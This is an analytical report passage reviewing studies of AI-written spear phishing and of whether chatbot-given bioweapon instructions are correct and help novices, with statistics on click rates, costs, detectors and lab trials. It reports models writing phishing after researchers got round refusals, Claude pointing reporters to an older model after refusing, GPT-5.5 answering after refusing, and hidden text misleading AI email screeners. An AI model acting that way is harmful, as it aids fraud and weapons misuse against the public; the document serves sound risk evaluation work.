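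These percentages are not click rates. The participants knew every message was fake, had no real work to distract them, and could not ignore emails as people often do. The study is more useful for comparing levels of detail and for the participants' explanations. About two-thirds of their comments on personal details cited those details as a reason to believe an email, and a third cited them as a reason to doubt it. One person rejected an email that mentioned lesson plans because their job didn't involve any, and another pointed out that their workplace had no events coordination team. Of the 62 comments about the use of email, 58 were negative, since participants expected certain requests to come by phone or through Microsoft Teams.

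The two studies are more compatible than their main results suggest. In the American survey, Francia and colleagues' participants supplied the details themselves, so the facts were correct, and the researchers told the model to use every one. The software in Braunschweig had to search the web for facts, sometimes confused people with similar names, and could leave out the most telling details. The American survey is closer to the situation of an attacker who has read a victim's stolen emails, while the Braunschweig study is closer to that of an attacker who starts with a list of addresses.

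### A smaller study in which AI matched human experts

In Braunschweig, a person did more than twice as well as the AI, but *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* found no difference between human experts and AI. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues did the study in 2024, with 101 volunteers from universities and the surrounding areas, and published it in February 2026. The click rate was 12 per cent for crude spam, 54 per cent for both emails by human experts and emails by AI alone, and 56 per cent for AI emails that a person had checked and improved.

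The groups were so small that these rates are very uncertain. The 54 per cent rates represent 14 of 26 people for AI and 13 of 24 for the experts. The true rate for AI could be anywhere from about 36 to 71 per cent. The study could easily have missed a real difference of 25 percentage points in either direction, so it does not establish that AI is as good as an expert. It does show that both did far better than the crude spam, which got three clicks from 26 people.

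The human experts also had a different task. In Braunschweig, the researcher wrote a separate email to each person. Heiding and colleagues' experts wrote one email for their whole group, in which an eminent researcher offered places on a multidisciplinary project, while the AI tailored each email to the recipient's work. Comparing one good human-written template with individual AI messages may be realistic for a large campaign, in which no expert has time to write to everyone, but it does not show whether people or the AI write better with the same information.

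A formatting mistake makes the experts' result even harder to interpret. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link accidentally covered most of the remaining text. Eight of the 11 people who received those emails clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended. The difference could easily be due to chance, but without the mistake the experts' click rate might have been well below the AI's.

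The AI was also much stronger than the one in Braunschweig. Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o to gather information about the volunteers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the emails. They judged 88 per cent of the profiles accurate and sufficient, though the volunteers had made profiling easier by stating their university and field when they signed up. About 40 per cent of those who got AI emails said the personal content increased their trust, compared with about 20 per cent of those who got the experts' email.

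AI phishing emails improved quickly between 2023 and 2024. Heiding and colleagues judged that 25 per cent of the AI emails from their 2023 research needed no changes, compared with 71 per cent of those from 2024. Human help with the 2024 emails took an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds per email, mostly for small changes of wording, and produced no measurable increase in clicks.

The much higher click rates have more to do with the recipients than with the AI. The volunteers had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" in return for a $5 gift card or donation, and nobody had mentioned phishing. Many were students or researchers who would welcome an offer of collaboration. The staff in Braunschweig had not volunteered and were expecting an attack. As a result, crude spam had a slightly higher click rate among the volunteers (12 per cent) than personalised AI emails had among the staff (10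 per cent). Click rates from one setting are therefore a poor guide to another, and only comparisons within the same experiment reveal much about AI.

### The origin of Microsoft's 54 per cent

A much larger audience has seen the 54 per cent figure in Microsoft's *AI's double-edged influence* (2025), an infographic based on the company's annual Digital Defense Report. It gives a "54% click-through rate for AI-automated phishing emails", against 12 per cent for standard attempts, but cites no study beside the figure. An endnote attributes all data to Microsoft's incident response team unless otherwise stated, so a reader could reasonably assume that the company had measured real attacks on its customers.

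The two percentages in Microsoft's report almost certainly come from Heiding and colleagues' study of 101 volunteers, which has exactly the same figures. SC Media's article on the report, *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*, also includes the claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, the same multiple that Heiding and colleagues give. Unrelated data from real attacks would be very unlikely to produce all three figures, and Heiding and colleagues finished their experiment before Microsoft published its report in October 2025.

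If so, a statistic that appears beside Microsoft's counts of billions of emails is based on 14 clicks among 26 people at or near universities. Its meaning also changed as it spread. The 4.5 times figure compares tailored AI emails with an adapted piece of spam, but PC Gamer's headline said people fall for AI phishing attempts 4.5 times more often "than human ones". In the original study, the human experts' email did exactly as well as the AI's.

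### Twelve clicks among 108 older volunteers

Heiding and Lermen sent the emails they had obtained by getting round chatbots' refusals to a different group, 108 older people. With help from a Reuters journalist, they recruited these volunteers through a seniors' community in southern California and a computer club in the north of the state. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a behavioural study on emails. Each received one to three messages, 268 in all, and 12 people clicked on a link.

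Heiding and Lermen describe these 12 people, 11 per cent of the group, as "compromised". But as a share of the emails, 12 clicks is about 4.5 per cent, close to the rates for generic emails in Braunschweig. The similarity makes sense because the researchers did not research each recipient and used shared templates, one of which offered a free coffee at a charity event.

A confidence interval shows how much 12 people out of 108 can reveal about older people like these. Wilson's method, which Heiding and Lermen also use, is suitable for small percentages. For an observed share *p* in a sample of *n*, the limits of the 95 per cent interval are

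(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

With *p* = 0.111 and *n* = 108, this becomes (0.129 ± 0.062) / 1.036, or about 6.5 to 18.4 per cent. The interval allows only for chance in the choice of people, not for the possibility that members of a computer club are more careful than other people their age, or that volunteers in a study about emails are more suspicious than usual.

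The trial cannot show that AI made the emails more effective, because nobody received an email written by a person. An ordinary scam email might also have fooled 12 people, or 20. The trial also cannot show which model is the most dangerous, because the emails differed in what they offered as well as in which model wrote them. Meta's model wrote 91 of the emails and got eight of the clicks, while the emails from DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT got none.

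Heiding and Lermen show that real people fell for phishing messages written by ordinary chatbots. One was an 85-year-old retired physician, who said in an interview that he had recently almost lost money to a real scam. His bank declined the transaction.

### What a click costs and what it earns

The case that AI makes phishing more dangerous depends more on AI's low cost than on its skill. In Braunschweig, web searches and computing for 4,010 personalised emails cost about $120, or $0.03 each. At that price, the 3,310 emails the researchers sent cost about $99 and produced 330 clicks, or about $0.30 per click.

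The 100 handwritten emails took seven minutes each. Heiding and colleagues value a fraudster's time at $34.55 an hour, the average American wage. At that rate, each email would cost $4.03. The emails drew 24 clicks, so each click would cost $16.80, about 56 times as much as with AI. At the world average wage, which they put at $2.25 an hour, a click would cost $1.09, less than four times as much as with AI. The actual saving depends on where the fraudster lives and what else they could earn, which is probably more than the average for anyone able to write such emails.

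Building the software also costs money. Heiding and colleagues estimate that their tool took 260 hours of work, worth $16,120. An attacker who saved $16.50 on every click would need almost 1,000 clicks, or nearly 10,000 emails, to recover that sum. For an attack on one small firm, writing the emails by hand would have been cheaper. Development has probably become much cheaper since 2024, because AI agents can now do a lot of the programming.

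Generic bulk email still costs less per click than personalised AI email. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of sending an email at about one cent, mainly for new web domains to replace those that spam filters block. At that price, and at the click rates of recipients about whom public information is available, a click costs about $0.17 with a generic email and $0.38 with a personalised AI one. Personalisation makes sense when an attacker wants more clicks from a limited list of targets, but a fraudster with millions of addresses may do better with one crude message.

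Even with a limited list, the extra clicks from personalised AI emails may not matter much if an attacker needs only one employee of a company to click. If 20 people receive a generic email and each has a 5.9 per cent chance of clicking, the chance of at least one click is 70 per cent. With personalised AI emails, at 10.4 per cent each, it is 89 per cent. If 200 people receive either email, at least one is practically certain to click.

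In all these trials, the link led to a harmless page. In a real attack, the criminal still needs the victim to enter a password, send money or run a malicious program after clicking, and some people will notice at that point that something is wrong. Even a stolen password may not be enough to get into an account. Microsoft (2025) estimates that modern multifactor authentication, which requires a further proof of identity at login, reduces the risk of a compromised account by more than 99 per cent. However, the same report describes attackers who wait until the victim has logged in and then steal the digital token that keeps the session open.

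None of the trials measured how many clicks would have led to a loss, so Heiding and colleagues used figures from marketing, where between 0.6 and 7.9 per cent of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35 per cent. At those rates, the 330 clicks in Braunschweig would have produced between 2 and 26 victims. People who have already believed a false email may be easier to exploit than shoppers, or they may become suspicious when they see the linked page.

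The estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable depends on these borrowed rates, an assumed gain of $136 per victim, and the volunteers' click rate of 54 per cent. Heiding and colleagues calculate that, at the median marketing rate, an AI campaign would recover its development costs after reaching about 9,900 people. If only 10 per cent clicked, as in Braunschweig, and everything else stayed the same, the campaign would have to reach about 69,000. At the lowest marketing rate it would never break even, because each email would cost slightly more than it earned. AI can still make phishing cheaper, but the size of the profit is largely guesswork.

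### Spam filters and AI detectors

The university in Braunschweig exempted the experiment's emails from its spam filter, but this probably did little to exaggerate the attack's effectiveness. When Czybik and colleagues tested 3,949 emails against the university's commercial security system, it flagged one.

Filters work better when they can use more than an email's text. An ordinary campaign sends the same message to thousands of people, so after a few reports a filter can recognise the rest. AI can write a different text for each recipient, which removes that clue, but attackers often reuse other details. Czybik and colleagues note that the names of their invented senders would have been enough to identify their campaign. Heiding and colleagues' emails went through the volunteers' normal filters. In preliminary tests, those filters had blocked several ordinary scam emails for suspicious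 wording, but none of the AI-written ones.

A language model can also judge whether an incoming email is suspicious. Heiding and colleagues gave 381 emails to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked how likely each was to be suspicious. If a score of 50 per cent or more counts as a detection, the model caught 97.25 per cent of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. It caught all the AI-written ones, including those it had written itself. The ten it missed all came from existing collections of conventional phishing emails, of which it caught only 81 per cent.

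There were no false alarms, but only 18 of the 381 emails were legitimate, so the true rate could be as high as 18 per cent. Even a rate of 1 per cent would be a problem, as it would be for a deepfake detector. Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1 per cent of all email is phishing, in which case about half of the warnings would be false.

The phishing emails were not very varied either. The researchers' tool produced 250 of them for invented people, all from the same instructions, and another 51 came from the experiment with volunteers. Like a deepfake detector, a language model may do worse on unfamiliar material. Claude often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion, but the address wouldn't look suspicious if the attacker wrote from a colleague's hijacked account.

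The results also depended heavily on the model. Given the same emails and the same question, GPT-4o caught only 15 per cent of the AI-written emails that had gone to real people and wrongly flagged two of the 18 legitimate ones. In an earlier test on 20 emails, asking directly whether an email was suspicious worked better than asking what its purpose was, but it led Mistral's model to raise many false alarms. Newer models may well do better, but a fair test would need thousands of genuine emails, including invitations from strangers.

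The cost of screening emails with AI is less of an obstacle for an office than for an email provider. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails with a leading model costs between $3 and $9. Microsoft screens about five billion emails a day, so even the cheapest of those models would cost it more than $16 million daily. A large provider would need to use a smaller model, or use the expensive one only for emails that simpler checks had flagged as suspicious.

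Attackers will adapt to any detector that becomes common. Heiding and Lermen point out that criminals can use the same models to revise an email until it passes. An email can also contain hidden text that misleads the AI system reading it. More fundamentally, a fraudulent invitation can match a genuine one word for word, so Heiding and Lermen place more hope in cryptographic proof of who sent a message. Czybik and colleagues prioritize limiting the damage after a click, for instance by restricting what each account can reach so that one employee's mistake does not expose the whole network.

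## Whether dangerous instructions from AI are correct

Unlike a phishing email, instructions for a weapon have to be correct to be of any use, and a reader without training may not notice an error. Researchers and reporters have published examples of chatbots giving such instructions far more often than experts have published checks of the instructions' accuracy.

### Correct instructions and convincing ones

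Instructions are correct if a competent person who followed them would get the promised result. Incorrect instructions can still be fluent (clear and confident), detailed (full of exact quantities and named products) and complete (covering every stage from start to finish). For example, a soufflé recipe can have all these qualities but fail because the oven temperature it gives is far too low.

The main weakness of a live demonstration of dangerous instructions is that an audience of non-experts cannot tell whether the instructions are correct. They can judge fluency and detail, and can roughly judge completeness by checking that no stage is obviously missing. Asking the model to clarify a step doesn't help much, because the clarification comes from the same model that may have made the mistake.

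Detail in a language model's answer is particularly misleading. People who can quote a catalogue number have usually done the work, so listeners reasonably take precision as a sign of knowledge, but a model's wrong number can look as precise as the right one. Chatbots have the same problem on harmless subjects. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) describes research on chatbots' health advice. The researchers warn that the answers can sound authoritative and still be flawed. They think one reason is that the models learn from forums and social media, and from only the 30 to 50 per cent of published studies that are freely available.

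A procedure can also fail even when most of its steps are right, as Stef Batalis concluded about the answers she reviewed for NBC News. Suppose a procedure has 13 steps, as one of CivAI's did, and each step has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all 13 are right is 51 per cent, and at 90 per cent per step it falls to 25 per cent. An expert could often spot and repair a bad step, so these figures matter most for novices.

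### The dispute over CivAI's instructions

The best-known dispute about correctness concerns CivAI's private biosecurity demonstration, which used two older models, one from Google and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CivAI says outside specialists found the steps "by and large correct", while Google said it could not verify research it had not seen. Siddharth Hiregowdara of CivAI told TIME that the models could give correct details as specific as catalogue numbers for laboratory tools. TIME noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen below the danger threshold in Anthropic's own trials, in which independent experts assess how much a model could help a novice.

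All these statements could be true. Instructions that are "by and large correct" could still contain one error that ruins the result. Anthropic measured something broader than correctness, because a novice can have correct instructions and still fail. Google did not say that the instructions were wrong. The public does not know how many reviewers CivAI had or what they marked as mistaken. The reviewers were specialists in biology, and TIME mentions no expert review of the bomb and gun instructions that Gemini produced in the same demonstration.

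CivAI has some independent support. Brent and McKelvey (2025) held conversations with three models from 2024, including a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. They report that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a dangerous virus, and conclude that such models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The conversations show only that two specialists judged the guidance accurate from reading it. One of the models, Meta's Llama 3.1, is open-weight, so if Brent and McKelvey are right, nobody can withdraw the capability.

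A panel chosen by neither CivAI nor the AI companies could settle whether the instructions are correct. CivAI would give it the complete transcripts in confidence, including the failed attempts. The panel would list the essential steps beforehand and grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It would also grade a sound procedure and one with deliberate mistakes. If the graders missed those mistakes, their approval of CivAI's material would mean little. The panel could then publish the number of fatal errors and keep everything else secret.

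Outside testers could judge whether the instructions are correct. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) suggest that such testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, may deserve more trust than the companies, which have an incentive to test too little or under-report what they find. A panel of outside testers would not resolve the disagreement with Anthropic about danger, because that would require observing novices using the instructions.

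### The conversations that scientists shared

Scientists have also judged chatbots' answers in their own fields. Several shared more than a dozen conversations for Dance's April 2026 New York Times investigation, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*.

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, tested a chatbot for an AI company before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot described how to plan an attack with a modified pathogen. Relman said it answered questions "that I hadn't thought to ask it", and he was so shaken that he went for a walk. The company then added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient. Relman is well qualified to recognise a dangerous answer, but a confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the chatbot, so outsiders cannot tell whether the released version would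 give the same answer.

Kevin Esvelt, whose test tubes had reached a White House meeting in 2023, supplied conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In one, Claude gave a recipe for a new substance harmful to animals, and Esvelt said a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, disagreed, saying there was an enormous difference between "producing plausible-sounding text and giving someone what they'd need to act". Esvelt and Sanderford may not have been arguing about the same thing, because an expert who read the recipe could judge whether the chemistry was sound but not whether an attacker would manage to use it.

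Another scientist, who requested anonymity, asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that compiles long reports, for a procedure for making a virus and received an 8,000-word answer. The scientist judged it not entirely accurate but still a significant help to someone with bad intentions. That is plausible for a reader who could recognise and correct the errors. The length might be a disadvantage for a novice, who would have more text to search for the mistake.

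The companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm, which is an objection about completeness rather than accuracy. Google's biologists also judged that Esvelt's conversations with Gemini contained only public information and were not harmful. If the information came from published science, it may well have been accurate, so their judgment is about how much the model added. Google said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests, including the one for the virus.

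The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the strategies "remarkably creative and realistic", and Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. But the scientists who supplied the transcripts had chosen them because they were alarming, and the newspaper gave no count of errors.

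Reporters asked Claude about an agricultural threat that Esvelt said Anthropic had already blocked. Claude refused and suggested continuing with an earlier version, which then discussed the threat in detail. Sanderford said the suggestion was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. Anthropic's policy is reasonable if those details were wrong or useless, but CivAI's reviewers would presumably doubt that they were.

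Relman and Esvelt wrote their own questions, but *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on questions from ordinary users. According to people familiar with the matter, experts in biology and terrorism reviewed exchanges from the summer of 2025 and judged some of them "deadly accurate". OpenAI said most of the requests concerned poisons, which are generally simpler to make than an infectious agent. Because the sources are unnamed and no figure is given for how many answers were accurate, the experts' judgement establishes little about ChatGPT's overall reliability.

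### How experts grade dangerous answers

In a careful grading exercise, experts write down what a good answer must contain before they see any answers. They then score each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it, which helps keep their high or low expectations of AI from affecting the scores. A good marking scheme also separates omissions from errors. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, says that graders in its test of very rare biological knowledge use one list of things an answer must include and another of things it must not.

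Anthropic graded entire plans in the trials that compared people using Claude with people using only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that biodefence experts scored each plan against a detailed list of key steps and separately counted critical failures. Counting failures matters because one bad step can make a plan worthless even if the other nine are good. People who used Claude 4 models produced plans with substantially fewer critical failures.

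But readers cannot check what those scores mean. Ho and Berg point out that Anthropic did not publish the marking scheme, and that the published threshold is puzzling. It appears to require five times the internet-only group's score of 25 per cent, which would be 125 per cent, and Anthropic had not said whether such a score was possible. The company has good reasons to keep a list of essential steps secret, but those reasons don't apply to the range of the scale.

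Experts can also question a model freely. In April 2026 three SecureBio biologists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours questioning pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They found its answers strong and accurate on subjects where it seldom refused. In the most convincing check, they described a set of samples and a research aim and asked for a series of experiments. The model's proposals largely matched a completed but unpublished study, so it could hardly have copied them. However, the biologists knew they were judging an AI model, and it often refused to go into detail on their own specialities in virology.

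In automated tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes produced a refusal and then submitted a partly correct answer anyway. This is a problem for anyone who grades compliance and correctness separately, because a grader who stopped reading at the refusal would have missed the answer.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so researchers also use written tests with fixed answers. The most informative public one is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which researchers at SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a Brazilian university introduced in April 2025. Each question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a picture, and asks about the likely cause. Virologists wrote the questions so that a web search would not answer them. The test-taker has to select every correct statement to get the mark.

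Chow reported in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent. According to eWeek, the virologists could use the internet, and o3 still beat 94 per cent of them. A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent and beat every virologist who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done.

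| Test-taker | Score on the VCT |
|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialities | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | 26.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.6% |
| o3 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | 52.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in CivAI's demonstration, outscored the virologists in both versions, even though Anthropic's trials had put it below the danger threshold. Either the threshold was too high or a good VCT score is not enough to make a model dangerous. DeepSeek-R1's score matters for a different reason. It is an open-weight model, so by April 2025 anyone could download a model that did better on these questions than the average specialist. (It does not process images, so its score presumably comes from the questions without pictures.)

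Comparisons between published scores need care. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released in November with a newer model, uses only the questions that need no images, on which experts scored 21.1 per cent. The report warns against treating its results as scores on the whole test. It also gives the number of questions in the full version as 279, whereas SecureBio gives 322. On the text-only questions, *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that the best score more than quadrupled between models released in late 2022 and those released in April 2025.

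The experts scored low even though they grow viruses for a living. The questions are deliberately difficult, and a virologist who gets two statements right but misses a third earns nothing. In the laboratory, the same person could try the most likely remedy, see what happened and ask a colleague, so the test probably understates what experts can achieve compared with a model. The low scores may also be a warning about expert review, because specialists who miss subtle faults in a test experiment could miss some in CivAI's instructions too.

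The VCT leaves out openly hazardous material, so a high score does not directly show that a model's weapons advice is correct. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is more relevant because it covers pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7 per cent on it, again above every expert. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for these tests, so the scores reflect the model's unfiltered performance, not what a ChatGPT customer would receive. Refusals distort some of the other results. Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but it refused more than 90 per cent of the questions, and those it answered may have been easier.

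### Chemistry and explosives

There is much less public evidence on chemical weapons and explosives. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared models on the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Experts scored 43.3 per cent. Every model scored higher, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score at 79.4 per cent. Two open-weight DeepSeek models scored 78.9 and 77.2 per cent.

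The test only weakly supports the framework's inference that current models could make hazardous chemical knowledge readily accessible. Ho and Berg think the test's questions often resemble a science quiz, and suggest this is because its designers mainly wanted to help developers remove hazardous knowledge from models. Choosing the right fact from a short list is also much easier than writing a procedure in which every quantity is right.

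There are many public examples of AI models giving instructions for explosives, but almost no public assessments of whether those instructions are correct. The expert review that NBC News published covered only biology. *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* (Abdullahi, 2025) described the NBC News test as turning a chatbot into "a weapons instructor". That description assumes the instructions were correct, which Batalis doubted of the ones she read.

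### What a written test misses

A correct written answer can still be impossible for the reader to follow. "Fold in the egg whites gently" is sound advice, but only someone with practice knows how gently. Scientists call this practical know-how tacit knowledge. Anthropic uses the term for both skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising a slight visual change at the right moment, and tips that experienced people pass on but nobody writes down.

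AI models can learn the tips if enough people mention them somewhere, and several researchers believe they have. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Chow that earlier models had theoretical but not practical knowledge, and that models were now acquiring "a concerning amount" of practical knowledge. Hiregowdara also says that CivAI's outputs include "tips and tricks" for laboratory work. The VCT results partly support these claims, since the test's questions were designed to test unwritten knowledge.

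Brent and McKelvey go further and argue that the barrier was never as high as many safety assessments assume. Their main example is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work and built a bomb. They use his case to identify elements of success that a language model could describe in words. The case is a counterexample to the view that such work always requires a teacher, but it is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and growing a virus may demand different skills. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared viruses to fine clocks in The New York Times and doubted that an amateur could take apart and reassemble a Swiss watch.

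Written tests cannot measure manual skill. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate its importance, because virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles, but they agree that researchers would need physical trials to find out how much it matters. They also point out that a model that fails written tests probably adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous because tests almost always leave out complications of real work.

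Some errors appear only when a person tries the procedure. An expert reader may approve a step that fails with a particular batch of material or depends on equipment the writer took for granted. Written tests also make the model's task easier. The virologists who wrote the VCT questions knew which details of a failed experiment mattered and included them. A novice whose experiment has failed may miss the crucial detail or describe it wrongly, and even an excellent model could then give the wrong advice.

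## Whether AI instructions help novices succeed

Correct instructions make no difference to a reader who would have succeeded without them, or who fails in spite of them. Researchers who test whether a model helps therefore measure its uplift:

uplift = success rate with AI and the internet − success rate with the internet alone

If 60 of 100 beginners bake a soufflé that rises when they have a chatbot and the internet, and 55 of 100 do so with the internet alone, the chatbot's uplift is five percentage points, however good its recipe was. A red-team demonstration measures neither success rate, because it doesn't include people following the instructions or a comparison group attempting the task without the model.

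Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, likewise argue that researchers studying weapons planning must settle beforehand who the users are, what they can already look up, how experts will score the results and how large a difference would matter. Researchers should also assign people at random to the groups with and without AI. If participants chose for themselves, the most enthusiastic might all pick AI, and the effect of their enthusiasm would look like help from the model.

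Many researchers report the ratio of two success rates instead of the difference between them, which can mislead. A rise from 1 to 3 per cent and a rise from 30 to 90 per cent both triple the success rate, but in 1,000 attempts the first adds 20 successes and the second adds 600.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI. Then 77 of them, chosen at random, got access to the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while the other 76 got the internet alone.

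The participants worked alone in a well-stocked laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours. They received goals but no procedures, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks were harmless but resembled the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the researchers registered, as their main measure, whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

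Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), an uplift of −1.4 percentage points. The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

Active Site also published the success rates for each task.

| Task | With AI and the internet | With the internet alone |
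|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. That difference just missed statistical significance in the full group (P = 0.059) and reached it among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). This result deserves some caution because the researchers made several such comparisons without correcting for their number, and people who stay to the end of a trial are no longer a random sample.

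People with AI also got further into the tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the early ones, so a lead at the start tends to persist. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people advance.

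The AI group did better on two of the three core tasks and nearly as well on the third, yet completed the whole set less often. If success at each task were independent of success at the others, multiplying the rates would give 2.0 per cent for the AI group and 1.2 per cent for the other. Both groups did better than that because the same able people tended to succeed at everything, so the completion rates depend on a handful of people. Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed which group did better.

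The five successes in the internet group show that a few people with almost no experience can teach themselves this kind of work in eight weeks without AI, at least when somebody else supplies the laboratory and the virus is easy to make. Experts had previously disagreed a great deal about this baseline, according to an article that Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, wrote for METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities.

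Most experts expected AI to help more than it did. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them. The typical forecast was a success rate of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent, and those of people with a record of accurate forecasting were the most accurate, at 8 and 16 per cent. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

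### How large an effect the trial could have missed

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that AI has no effect, or that the trial was too small to find one. The size of the groups shows how large an effect this trial could reliably detect. Let *p*₁ be the success rate with the internet alone, *p*₂ the rate with AI, and *n* the number of people in each group. For a conventional test, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the smallest detectable difference is approximately

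*p*₂ − *p*₁ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*)

Solving for *p*₂ with *p*₁ = 0.066 and *n* = 76 gives about 0.22. AI would therefore have had to more than triple the success rate, from 6.6 to roughly 22 per cent, for the researchers to detect the effect reliably. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement and lowers the required rate to 20 or 21 per cent. Since the internet group had five successes, the AI group needed 13 for a significant result.

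The trial was less able to detect an effect than planned because the tasks turned out to be much harder than pilot tests had suggested. The researchers chose its size on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual success rate without AI, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise to about 12 per cent) and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17 per cent).

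A 95 per cent confidence interval for the uplift runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. A true success rate of 22 per cent with AI is very unlikely, since it would almost never produce only four successes among 77 people. A doubling of the baseline, to about 13 per cent, is just inside the interval. The interval also includes a substantial drop in success with AI.

To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and found that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the one they had registered. A modest benefit from the models of mid-2025 still seems more likely than none. Righetti gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. A trial of this size could not reliably detect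 an uplift much smaller than that, so a repeat designed to find one would need more people or easier tasks.

### A large effect on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), also released in February 2026, reported a very different result. The study gave 57 biology novices difficult problems that they could solve at a computer. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

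AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, about three and a half times as high. The researchers describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Its 95 per cent interval, 2.63 to 6.87, leaves little doubt that AI helped.

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet and 27.7 per cent with AI, while experts who could use the internet scored 22.2 per cent. On the test about especially dangerous pathogens, novices with AI scored 41.3 per cent and experts scored 31.0 per cent. Experts did better on a test of molecular biology, scoring 32.5 per cent against 25.3 per cent for novices with AI.

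The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 per cent by itself, almost twice the score of the novices using AI. Novices sometimes overruled a correct answer or failed to ask for one, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. On a general short-answer test, however, people and models together did clearly better than either alone.

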